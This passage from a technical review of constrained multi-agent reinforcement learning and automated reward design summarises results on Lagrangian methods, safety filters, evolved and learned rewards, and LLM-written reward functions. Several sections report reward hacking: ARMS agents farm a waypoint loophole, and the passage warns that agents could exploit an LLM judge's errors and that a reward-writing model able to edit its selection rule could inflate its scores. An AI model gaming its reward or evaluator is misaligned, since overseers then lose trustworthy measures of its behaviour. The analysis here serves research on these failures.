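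### Choosing limits instead of weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limits are easier for designers to specify than penalty weights. They were working on video-game characters, and trained an agent to reach a goal under up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each rule, and trained an agent for every combination:

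| Rules | Combinations tried | Agents that kept the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Many |
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 343 | 0 |

Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits. The cost was 1 on any step where the agent broke a rule and 0 otherwise, so "out of lava 99% of the time" became a limit of 0.01 on the average cost. With other kinds of cost, a sensible limit can be as hard to guess as a weight. They mention a study in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find out what costs were typical.

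Agents with one limit learned the task and stayed within the limit, but agents with five limits obeyed them all and never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent learned even faster when the multiplier for this requirement could also increase the weight on its ordinary reward for making progress.

This is good evidence that workable weights become rare as rules are added. It is weaker evidence that constraints make designers' work easier, because nobody measured how long people took with either approach, and the search tried only seven values per weight. The constrained method also had to be modified before it could handle five rules, and all the experiments used a single agent.

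### Who pays for a collision?

With several agents, the designer has to decide which agents' costs increase after a collision. As in racing, increasing both robots' costs makes the one not at fault timid, while increasing only the cost of the robot at fault requires a rule for deciding fault. A shared team cost avoids that decision but makes it harder for each robot to learn which collisions it could have prevented.

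*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own costs and limits. The agents play a constrained Markov game with a shared reward. Each agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so other agents affect that cost only by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may hit nobody but cause traffic that endangers other cars later.

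A single limit for the team is simpler than separate limits for each agent. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) average the agents' costs and use one multiplier for all of them. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) also uses a shared budget. But if four robots may average 1 collision each, one of them can have 4 as long as the others have none. Separate limits of 1 rule this out, but they can be wasteful, because a robot in a busy aisle has to slow down even when the other three never use their allowance.

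Constraints also change what counts as an equilibrium, since one agent's options can depend on what the others do. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) defines a constrained Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone to another strategy that the constraints still allow. Suppose two robots share a corridor with a combined limit of 10 trips an hour, and each robot earns 1 for every trip it makes. Any split of all 10 trips is an equilibrium, even 10 and 0, because neither robot can add a trip without breaking the limit.

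Debreu (1952) and Rosen (1965) proved that equilibria exist in constrained games under certain conditions on the players' utilities, but finding one by learning is harder. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, each agent has its own limits and penalty weights (Lagrange multipliers), and the agents repeatedly solve an unconstrained game using the current weights. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) solve one agent's constrained problem at a time. They prove that this method reaches an equilibrium in games that are small enough to store in a table and where a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy.

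Even a team with a shared reward may have no fixed penalty weight that works. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show this in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a game that amounts to two robots choosing between two rooms. The team earns a reward whenever the robots choose the same room, and they must meet in each room on at least one step in sixteen. With a shared coin, they could meet at every step and satisfy both requirements. If they choose independently, the best they can do is for each to pick the first room a quarter of the time and the second room otherwise. They then meet in the first room on 1/16 of steps and in the second on 9/16, or 62.5% in total.

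No multiplier values lead the robots to this policy. A multiplier acts as a bonus for meeting in a neglected room, and whatever the bonuses are, the robots do best by always meeting in the same room. When Chen and colleagues ran the multiplier method, the robots switched back and forth between the two rooms. Both requirements hold on average over training, but if a designer stops training and saves the current policy, that policy breaks a requirement.

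Chen and colleagues also propose a method without multipliers. It improves a safety score when that score is too low, and improves the reward otherwise. The method comes close to the best policy in this game. In a second game, it never meets the requirement when it starts from certain policies, while the multiplier method finds the best policy in one round.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues developed two methods for constrained Markov games. In the first, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), the agents update their policies one at a time in random order. Each agent makes the change that most increases the team's estimated reward, given the changes its teammates have just made. Its estimated costs must stay within its limits, and its new policy must stay close to the old one. If no change satisfies these conditions, the agent updates its policy solely to reduce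 its costs.

The small steps matter because an agent's costs also depend on its teammates' policies. Gu and colleagues prove a bound on this effect that shrinks as the policy changes get smaller. If training starts within the cost limits, the idealised algorithm therefore never lowers the team's expected reward or lets an expected cost exceed its limit. The practical version relies on samples and approximations, so it does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit, as *SafeDiSTL* points out.

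The second method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, is a version of PPO with multipliers. It scores each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, where an advantage is how much more reward or cost the action brings than expected. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5 scores 1.5 when λ is 1, so training makes it more likely, but −0.5 when λ is 5, so training makes it less likely. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method takes less computation than MACPO but offers no hard guarantee. In Gu and colleagues' pseudocode, the multipliers restart at zero in every iteration. In the experiments, the multipliers had five steps to rise, which the researchers say can be too few early in training.

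Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. On the Ant robots, the cost was 1 for every step on which the robot came within 1.8 metres of a wall or fell over. Both methods soon brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which ignore the cost limits, kept exceeding them. Staying within the limits usually meant earning less reward, and no method earned more than HAPPO on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than ordinary MAPPO.

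### Newer results

Shmueli and Shperberg compared both methods with their own, CA-MAMBA, on robots that had to stay below a speed limit. CA-MAMBA learns a simulator of the environment, including its costs, and trains the policies mostly inside it. It sets the price from the cost of real episodes, because the simulator underestimated real costs by about a third in the two cases where they measured this under a learned price. The limit was 25 speeding steps per episode. Each cell gives the reward, with the cost in brackets:

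| Robot | MACPO, 10 million steps | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million steps | CA-MAMBA, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 798 (10.5) | 1,580 (1.4) | 1,836 (17.4) |
| Ant, four agents | 1,287 (23.6) | 1,866 (0.1) | 1,574 (0.5) |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 1,374 (22.0) | 1,141 (0.0) | 2,527 (16.6) |

All the average costs are within the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed far below it, so the limit itself probably didn't reduce its reward on HalfCheetah.

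The limits were harder to meet in StarCraft battles, where the cost was the number of units lost, plus the number of survivors if any enemies remained at the end. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both other methods in 23 of 24 settings, but met only 5 of the 12 limits that allowed some losses. MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of those 12 after 5 million steps.

In a battle between two groups of eight marines, with a limit of zero losses, Shmueli and Shperberg also compared learned and fixed prices within CA-MAMBA. A price of 1 gives cost and reward equal weight:

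| Price of cost | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |

With a fixed penalty of 5, the agents avoided combat until time ran out, the usual result of an oversized penalty. Learning the penalty prevented this without anyone having to choose its size, but did no better than a well-chosen fixed penalty. Setting the limit to zero also defeats part of the purpose of learning the penalty, because the constrained quantity can never fall below the limit and so the penalty can only rise.

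The same fixed penalty weight can suit one cost limit and not another. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 5, the learned weight rose too slowly and the cost ended at 3.6 times the limit, while a fixed weight of 1 met the limit with about the same reward. With a limit of 25, the learned weight met the limit, and the fixed weight lost 10% to 25% of the reward by being more cautious than the designer required.

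### Rare disasters and unstable prices

A limit on average cost allows rare disasters. A robot that does 1 unit of damage every shift has the same average as one that does none for 99 shifts and 100 units in the next. Discounting also reduces the weight of later damage. With γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps into an episode keeps less than 1% of its weight. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, object to most constrained methods because a limit on total discounted cost doesn't ensure safety at every moment.

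A designer can partly fix this by redefining the cost. If the cost is 1 for any shift with more than 10 units of damage and 0 for all others, a limit of 0.001 rules out the robot with the rare disasters. But even if no disaster occurs, checking this limit takes data from about 3,000 shifts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Adaptive penalties can also oscillate. When careless neighbours double the delivery robot's collisions, a step size of 1 makes its penalty alternate between 4 and 6. The robot then alternates between 4 collisions per shift and standing still. With a step size of 0.5, the penalty falls from 8 to 5 and stays there.

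The average cost can approach the limit even while the price swings. Each collision over the limit adds η to the price, so the average excess over K rounds is at most the total rise in the price divided by ηK. In the delivery robot's first four rounds, the price rose by 7.5 and the average excess was 7.5/4, or about 1.9 collisions. The robot's price never exceeds 8, so the average excess over 100 rounds is at most 8/100, or 0.08. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a similar bound for CA-MAMBA.

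That bound does not help if the multiplier keeps growing, as it does when no policy can meet the limit. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by forbidding an agent to ever touch the ground. The multiplier grew until the critic's errors exploded and the agent's performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the multipliers so that they and the weight on the task reward always added up to 1.

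Violations during training are harder to avoid, because a penalty weight that starts near zero rises only after the agent exceeds the limit. On the two-agent Ant, CA-MAMBA averaged 83 speeding steps per episode after 800,000 training steps, more than three times the limit, and ended at 17. Like delayed penalties, this approach is safe only in a simulator. Alatur and colleagues guarantee safe exploration, but only for their restricted class of games.

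### Blocking unsafe actions

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes another if a model predicts a violation. The program that removed fatal moves from the Pommerman agents' choices was a simple filter. Because a filter applies to every action from the first step of training, it can prevent the rare disasters that a constraint on an average would allow. Shmueli and Shperberg note that its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model.

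The model also has to predict far enough ahead. A robot moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 6 metres from a wall, no action can prevent the crash, so the filter has to intervene earlier. Methods from control theory can calculate when to intervene, but Gu and colleagues point out that these methods need specific assumptions about how the system moves.

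In a multi-agent system, an action's safety depends on what the other agents are about to do. Suppose two robots reach a crossing at the same time. They will collide if each robot's filter is designed to assume the other will wait, and both will wait indefinitely if each filter is designed to assume the other will go. The designer needs a priority rule, or a filter that checks the joint action before either robot moves.

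A filter also can't easily replace a limit on something that is acceptable in moderation, such as blocking an aisle for up to 5% of a shift, because no single action breaks that rule. Agents trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it, since they never experience the consequences of the blocked actions. A warehouse could use both methods, with a constraint on how often robots block the aisles and a filter to stop them from driving into people.

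## Learning and generating reward functions automatically

An adjustable penalty weight saves the designer from guessing one number, but the designer still has to decide what to reward and what to penalise. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

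The researchers then watched 30 practitioners design a reward for a single agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added something to it. 53% submitted a reward function that favoured the wrong behaviour for at least some positions of the food and water.

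The main cause was that participants ranked the four states by how good they seemed, without working out what the rewards would add up to. One of them chose:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent gets ten meals before it becomes thirsty. A round trip earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 in 28 steps. If the agent stays by the water and is thirsty on one step in ten, it earns 28 × (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1), or about 4.8, in the same time. It therefore does best by staying there to drink and never eating.

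A reward function can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task. The functions' rankings with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). With one function, agents trained with DDQN, a form of deep Q-learning, spent 232,055 steps without hunger over the whole of training, while agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, spent only 107. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still large. For the same reason, when several agents learn at once, a reward tuned against one set of partners may fail with another.

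Automatic methods replace some of this guesswork with a search or a trained model. Something still has to judge which behaviour is good, and agents may find ways to exploit it:

| Method | What judges the behaviour | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searching over reward weights | Wins against other agents in training | Agents beat those opponents but not others |
| Learning from ranked episodes | The original sparse reward | Agents exploit any loophole in that reward |
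| Rewards written by a language model | A person or a model that compares trained agents | Agents look better than they are |
| Potentials from images | The match between a picture and a description | A poor match steers learning the wrong way |
| Checking a reward before training | Recorded human preferences | The recordings leave out the behaviour that matters |

### Searching over reward weights

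In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained DeepMind agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. Each agent had its own table of rewards for these events, and the system improved the agents and their tables in two loops.

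In the inner loop, each agent learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of its own event rewards. In the outer loop, a method called population-based training changed the rewards to raise the agent's chance of winning. It worked on a population of 30 agents that played with and against each other:

1. The program picked two agents and estimated from their Elo ratings how often a team of one would beat a team of the other. The paper gives a threshold of 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 Elo points between individual agents.
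2. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, rewards and training settings.
3. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.
4. The agent played at least 1,000 games before its rewards could change again.

If each of the 13 rewards independently has a 5% chance of changing, about half of the copies keep all of them unchanged (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Doubling a reward takes four multiplications by 1.2. Multiplying by 0.8 or 1.2 can't change a reward's sign, so an agent can get the opposite sign only by copying another agent that already has it.

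The result of the game was too sparse a signal for the inner loop, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. It was enough for the outer loop, because choosing between two agents only requires knowing which one wins more often over many games, not which of an agent's 4,500 actions in a game made the difference.

The rewards changed as the agents improved. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. The outer loop therefore found a reward schedule that a designer would otherwise have had to set by hand.

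Agents trained by self-play on the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players, while the full system clearly passed them. Pairs of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than pairs of agents. However, the full system also had more varied opponents and a different neural network, so the evolved rewards explain only part of its lead over the self-play agents.

The outer loop selects agents by the games they win rather than the event points they collect, but it only counts games within the population. Two professional game testers played against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours they could win consistently by mapping the routes the agents usually took and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the outer loop is greedy. It selects whatever is winning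 now, so it may discard a reward that would have worked better later.

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, tried a similar search while training the right-hand paddle in Pong. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent, between the paddles and behind the agent. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each region, and at every step the agent received the value for the region the ball was in. This allowed only eight possible functions, few enough to check them all. The search started with three of them. After each million steps of training, it dropped the worst function for each of three goals (winning points, losing points and keeping rallies going) and added two new ones.

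The table shows the functions that survived, a close rival and two comparisons, each tested for 100,000 steps after 9 million steps of training:

| Regions that pay 1 | Survived for the goal of | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | Winning | 505 | 385 | 112 |
| Behind the opponent and between the paddles | Long rallies | 161 | 286 | 223 |
| None | Losing | 0 | 1,374 | 73 |
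| Between the paddles only | – | 98 | 338 | 229 |
| Ordinary reward: 1 per point scored | – | 482 | 289 | 130 |
| Random play | – | 65 | 975 | 96 |

When the goal was to lose, the reward function that survived gives no reward. An agent that learns nothing from its reward loses nearly every point, so it meets the goal as well as one that learns to lose. Four of the other seven functions did about as well, and which of the five survived was a matter of chance.

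The choice for long rallies was also close. After 8 million steps, the surviving function was well ahead of its rival (253 steps per point to 181), but after 9 million it was slightly behind. For winning, the ordinary reward led to slightly more points won per test on average over the whole of training (361 to 337), though its results were less consistent. The search found usable rewards from only a goal, but with noisy training and one short test per round, it couldn't reliably distinguish good rewards from slightly better ones.

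### Learning a dense reward from ranked episodes

A program can also train a neural network to produce the reward. Abboud and Gal do this in ARMS (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems) to turn a sparse reward into a dense one. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents play and learn from the network's current rewards while the program stores short segments of their play. In the second, the program draws pairs of segments, checks which earned more of the original reward and adjusts the network to give that segment the higher total reward.

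Suppose the network gives the better segment a total of x and the worse one y. Its estimated probability that the first is better is

P = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

and its loss is −log P. With totals of 0.5 and 0.2, P is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. With the totals the other way round, the loss would be 0.85, so training pushes the better segment's total up and the other's down. (The paper's formula has the worse segment's total on top, which would teach the network the opposite. This is probably a misprint.)

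The learned reward replaces the original one and isn't potential-based, so the theorem about potential-based shaping doesn't apply. Abboud and Gal instead prove that, when the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's best responses stay the same if the old and new rewards rank all its possible episodes in the same order. If the rankings match for every agent, whatever policies the others follow, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

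The proof assumes that neither the game nor the agents' policies involve chance. If either does, the order of the outcomes isn't enough, because the agent also has to weigh how much better one is than another. In the Stag Hunt, raising the reward for moving the heavy box together from 4 to 10 leaves that order unchanged. But if B goes to the box half the time, the increase changes A's best choice from the parcel (an expected reward of 2.5 against 2) to the box (5 against 2.5). Agents trained with PPO choose their actions at random throughout training, so the assumption usually fails for them.

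The proof also requires the two rewards to agree on every possible episode. In practice, the network learns from a sample of 16-step segments, some of which contain no reward. The theorem is a reason to try ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network preserves the equilibria.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on 8 to 32 agents that had to reach goals on a crowded 20 × 20 grid. An agent that reached its goal got a new one. Each agent saw a suggested route and earned 0.01 whenever it moved onto one of the route's waypoints, but the researchers withheld these rewards and gave them out only every 20 steps. They compared ARMS with no shaping and with a potential based on distance. The table gives the original reward that agents trained with IPPO were earning at the end of training, followed by the number of goals the whole team reached in a 256-step test:

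| Agents | Reward, no shaping | Reward, distance potential | Reward, ARMS | Goals reached, ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 2.6 |

ARMS earned by far the most reward, but its agents hardly ever reached a goal. They had learned to step off a waypoint and back on, which earned 0.01 every second step. Following the route would have earned 0.01 every step, but agents that kept blocking each other early in training rarely discovered this. The reward network then received mostly segments of agents going back and forth, so it had little basis for rewarding other behavior, and the agents had little reason to try it.

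When the researchers raised the setting that encourages exploration from 0.023 to 0.35, the teams of 8, 16 and 32 reached about 9, 8 and 30 goals, a large improvement but still no more than about one goal per agent. The paper gives no comparable figures for training without shaping or with the distance potential, so it is unclear whether ARMS helps agents reach more goals. ARMS agents did collide less on 50 new maps, with 4.3 collisions per step among 32 agents, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with the distance potential.

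The original reward has a loophole because an agent receives it again for returning to the same waypoint. A network that learns to rank segments by that reward will reproduce the loophole, even if its rankings are accurate.

All the agents in ARMS share one reward network. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each agent its own network, which used only that agent's observations. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. They scored −24.2 on average, about the same as IPPO agents without reward networks (−23.2), while MAPPO scored 1.9.

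This experiment doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title. It covers one task with three training runs per method, and the scores are hard to interpret. MAPPO covered only 0.27 landmarks on average, compared with 0.89 and 0.96 for the other two methods, although the reward mainly penalises agents for their distance from the landmarks. The paper also doesn't explain what the reward networks learned from, beyond stating that they were trained jointly with the policies. In ARMS, the ranking by the original reward at least provides a separate test of whether the network is right.

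### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as ordinary code, which a designer can read and edit. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* describes a system that Sony's researchers built to do this for racing. The user supplies one sentence, which in the main experiment asked for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship. The system then repeats five steps:

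1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the sentence and a list of the data available from the game, and writes ten reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms. If the code fails on randomly chosen data, the model has to fix it.
2. A filter keeps the five functions that agree best with the preferences collected in earlier rounds.
3. The system trains one agent on each of the five, for a fifth of the time that GT Sophy needs.
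4. GPT-4.1, which can also process images, looks at driving data and video from each pair of agents and picks the better one. The ten comparisons produce a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and writes a comment. The next prompt contains this comment, the agent's reward function and a record of its training.

After four rounds, the system trains a final agent at full length. The researchers ran the whole search ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, whose reward experts had refined over years. An agent counted as fair if its contact time and time off the course were no worse than the highest values among five GT Sophy agents. They also tested two reduced versions:

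| Version | Final agents that counted as fair | Final agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Three wins in ten is impressive for a system that starts from one sentence, but the search takes a lot of computing power. The 20 shorter training runs in each search add up to four full ones, and a full run takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The version with one agent per round used a fifth of that computing power, so the comparison shows that trying more rewards helped, but not that the ranking and filtering did.

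The human comments mattered more. Without them, most of the final agents hit other cars or left the track too often. The comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the game and the purpose of the experiment, so another user's comments might have helped less.

Ten people familiar with the game judged some of the same pairs of agents that GPT-4.1 judged. The model's choices matched theirs 74% of the time, while they agreed with each other 79% of the time. When the model was given only video, its agreement fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An agent trained to maximise the model's approval could probably learn to exploit its errors. Here the agents trained only on the written reward, and the model chose among just five of them per round, so there was little pressure towards behaviour that exploited those errors. The risk would be greater in a search over thousands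 of agents.

The language model proposed much the same terms each time, so the generated reward functions differed mainly in their weights. When the researchers re-tuned the weights of the other functions to match one of the best, nearly all of them became almost perfectly correlated with it. An outer loop like the one in Capture the Flag might find better weights for those terms, but nobody has yet tried this on the system.

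*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that descriptions such as "robots should work together efficiently without collisions" should replace hand-built rewards because language conveys concepts directly. But this description doesn't specify how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one collision, and the size of the collision penalty depends on that tradeoff. If the designer doesn't decide it, the weights the language model writes will be based on a guess.

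Newer systems that design rewards for teams give the language model more evidence. Most earlier ones report how training went and leave the model to infer which incentive caused a failure. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) instead measures which actions the reward favours and how it credits cooperation, and passes these measurements to the model.

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lets a language model inspect the environment's code, the training records and the agents' behaviour, and test draft rewards in short training runs. With the same number of drafts and trial runs, this did better than giving the model a fixed set of diagnostics (84.2%) or statistics on each part of the reward (79.2%). The language model can't change the learning algorithm or the rule that selects the final reward. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that could edit the selection rule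 could improve its results without writing better rewards.

### Potentials from images

A model that compares pictures with text can also supply the reward during play. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in eleven-a-side Google Research Football, where the task reward came only from goals. Their system draws the current match state as an image. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then scores how well the image fits an instruction, such as one describing cooperative attacking play. This score is the potential in potential-based shaping and is set to zero at the end of the match, so the players can't accumulate shaping reward by repeatedly returning to states that score well.

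One instruction doesn't suit a whole training run, so a second, larger model analyzes a replay after every 50 rounds of training and picks the next instruction from a prepared list. Teams trained with a single fixed instruction developed a clear style. For example, an attacking instruction led to more shots, and a dribbling instruction led to more completed passes.

The CLIP-guided team with changing instructions ended with a higher win rate than teams trained with IPPO, MAPPO or HAPPO. It also beat MAPPO with a shaping potential based on how dangerous each position on the pitch was in 2018 World Cup matches. On the harder setting, the CLIP-guided team learned to hold a formation and pass, while the other teams ended up with one player dribbling towards goal as teammates drifted to the corners or the edge of the pitch.

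Ma and colleagues describe this as aligning the players with human common sense. The potential-based form doesn't change which policies are best, so the instructions can't have made good passing more valuable than it already was. They must have helped the players find a better policy than the one where the others got stuck. A misleading instruction could similarly leave the players stuck with a worse policy, though it couldn't make bad football optimal.

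### Checking a reward before training

Most of these methods have to train an agent to find out whether a reward is any good. The trajectory alignment coefficient is a cheaper test. Someone looks at pairs of recorded episodes and says which of each pair is better, and a program checks whether the reward function gives the preferred episode the higher return. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

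where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y pairs that only the person does. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

Take the reward for the box robots from the start of the report: 1 for delivery, 0.1 for each forward push and −0.3 for each bump. Without discounting, four episodes earn:

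| Episode | Original reward | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A: delivers the box | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B: delivers the box after one bump | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| C: pushes the box back and forth for 40 steps | 2.0 | 0 |
| D: does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to D, and D to C, since C wastes battery power. Of the six possible pairs, the original reward ranks the three without C correctly and the three with C incorrectly, so its coefficient is 0. The shaped reward ranks five pairs correctly and scores C and D as equal, so its coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

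The test depends on which episodes were recorded. Without episode C, the original reward would have scored a perfect 1, and the robots would still have learned to push the box back and forth. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, describe the same problem in rewards learned from data. Such a reward can be accurate on that data and still produce a bad policy, mainly because training leads the agent into situations that the data doesn't represent.

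The filter in Sony's system probably contributed little because it had too few comparisons. It used a simpler version of the coefficient, which predicted the preferred agent clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Each search collected ten per round, for a total of at most 30.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people tune rewards. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with a single agent. All of them saw which of two episodes an expert preferred and the return their weights gave each one. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported about 30% less mental effort.

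With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The 20% average for five people has a standard error of 20 points, which means that one reward function worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient also didn't save much work, since people who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, versus 50 for the rest.

The researchers therefore also trained reward functions to maximise the coefficient directly. Counting agreements provides no gradient for a learning algorithm, so they replaced each count with tanh(α × the difference in return), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The resulting loss can't exceed 2 for any pair, so a few mistaken labels can't outweigh many correct ones. By comparison, the usual loss, which ARMS also uses, is about 10 when a reward ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 10.

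In Gran Turismo 7, the new loss gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, compared with 0.5 for the usual loss, and the resulting agents were 7 seconds a lap faster. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with the new loss landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual loss, though this difference could be due to chance. Agents trained on the simulator's hand-designed reward succeeded every time.

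Muslimani and colleagues also gave the method two opposite sets of preferences for racing against other cars. It learned a collision penalty close to zero from preferences for aggressive driving, and a penalty of 2.4, nearly five times the default, from preferences for timid driving. Agents trained with the higher penalty hit other cars less often and finished further back. Both rewards fit the preferences that produced them, so designers can't use a high coefficient to decide which kind of driver they want.
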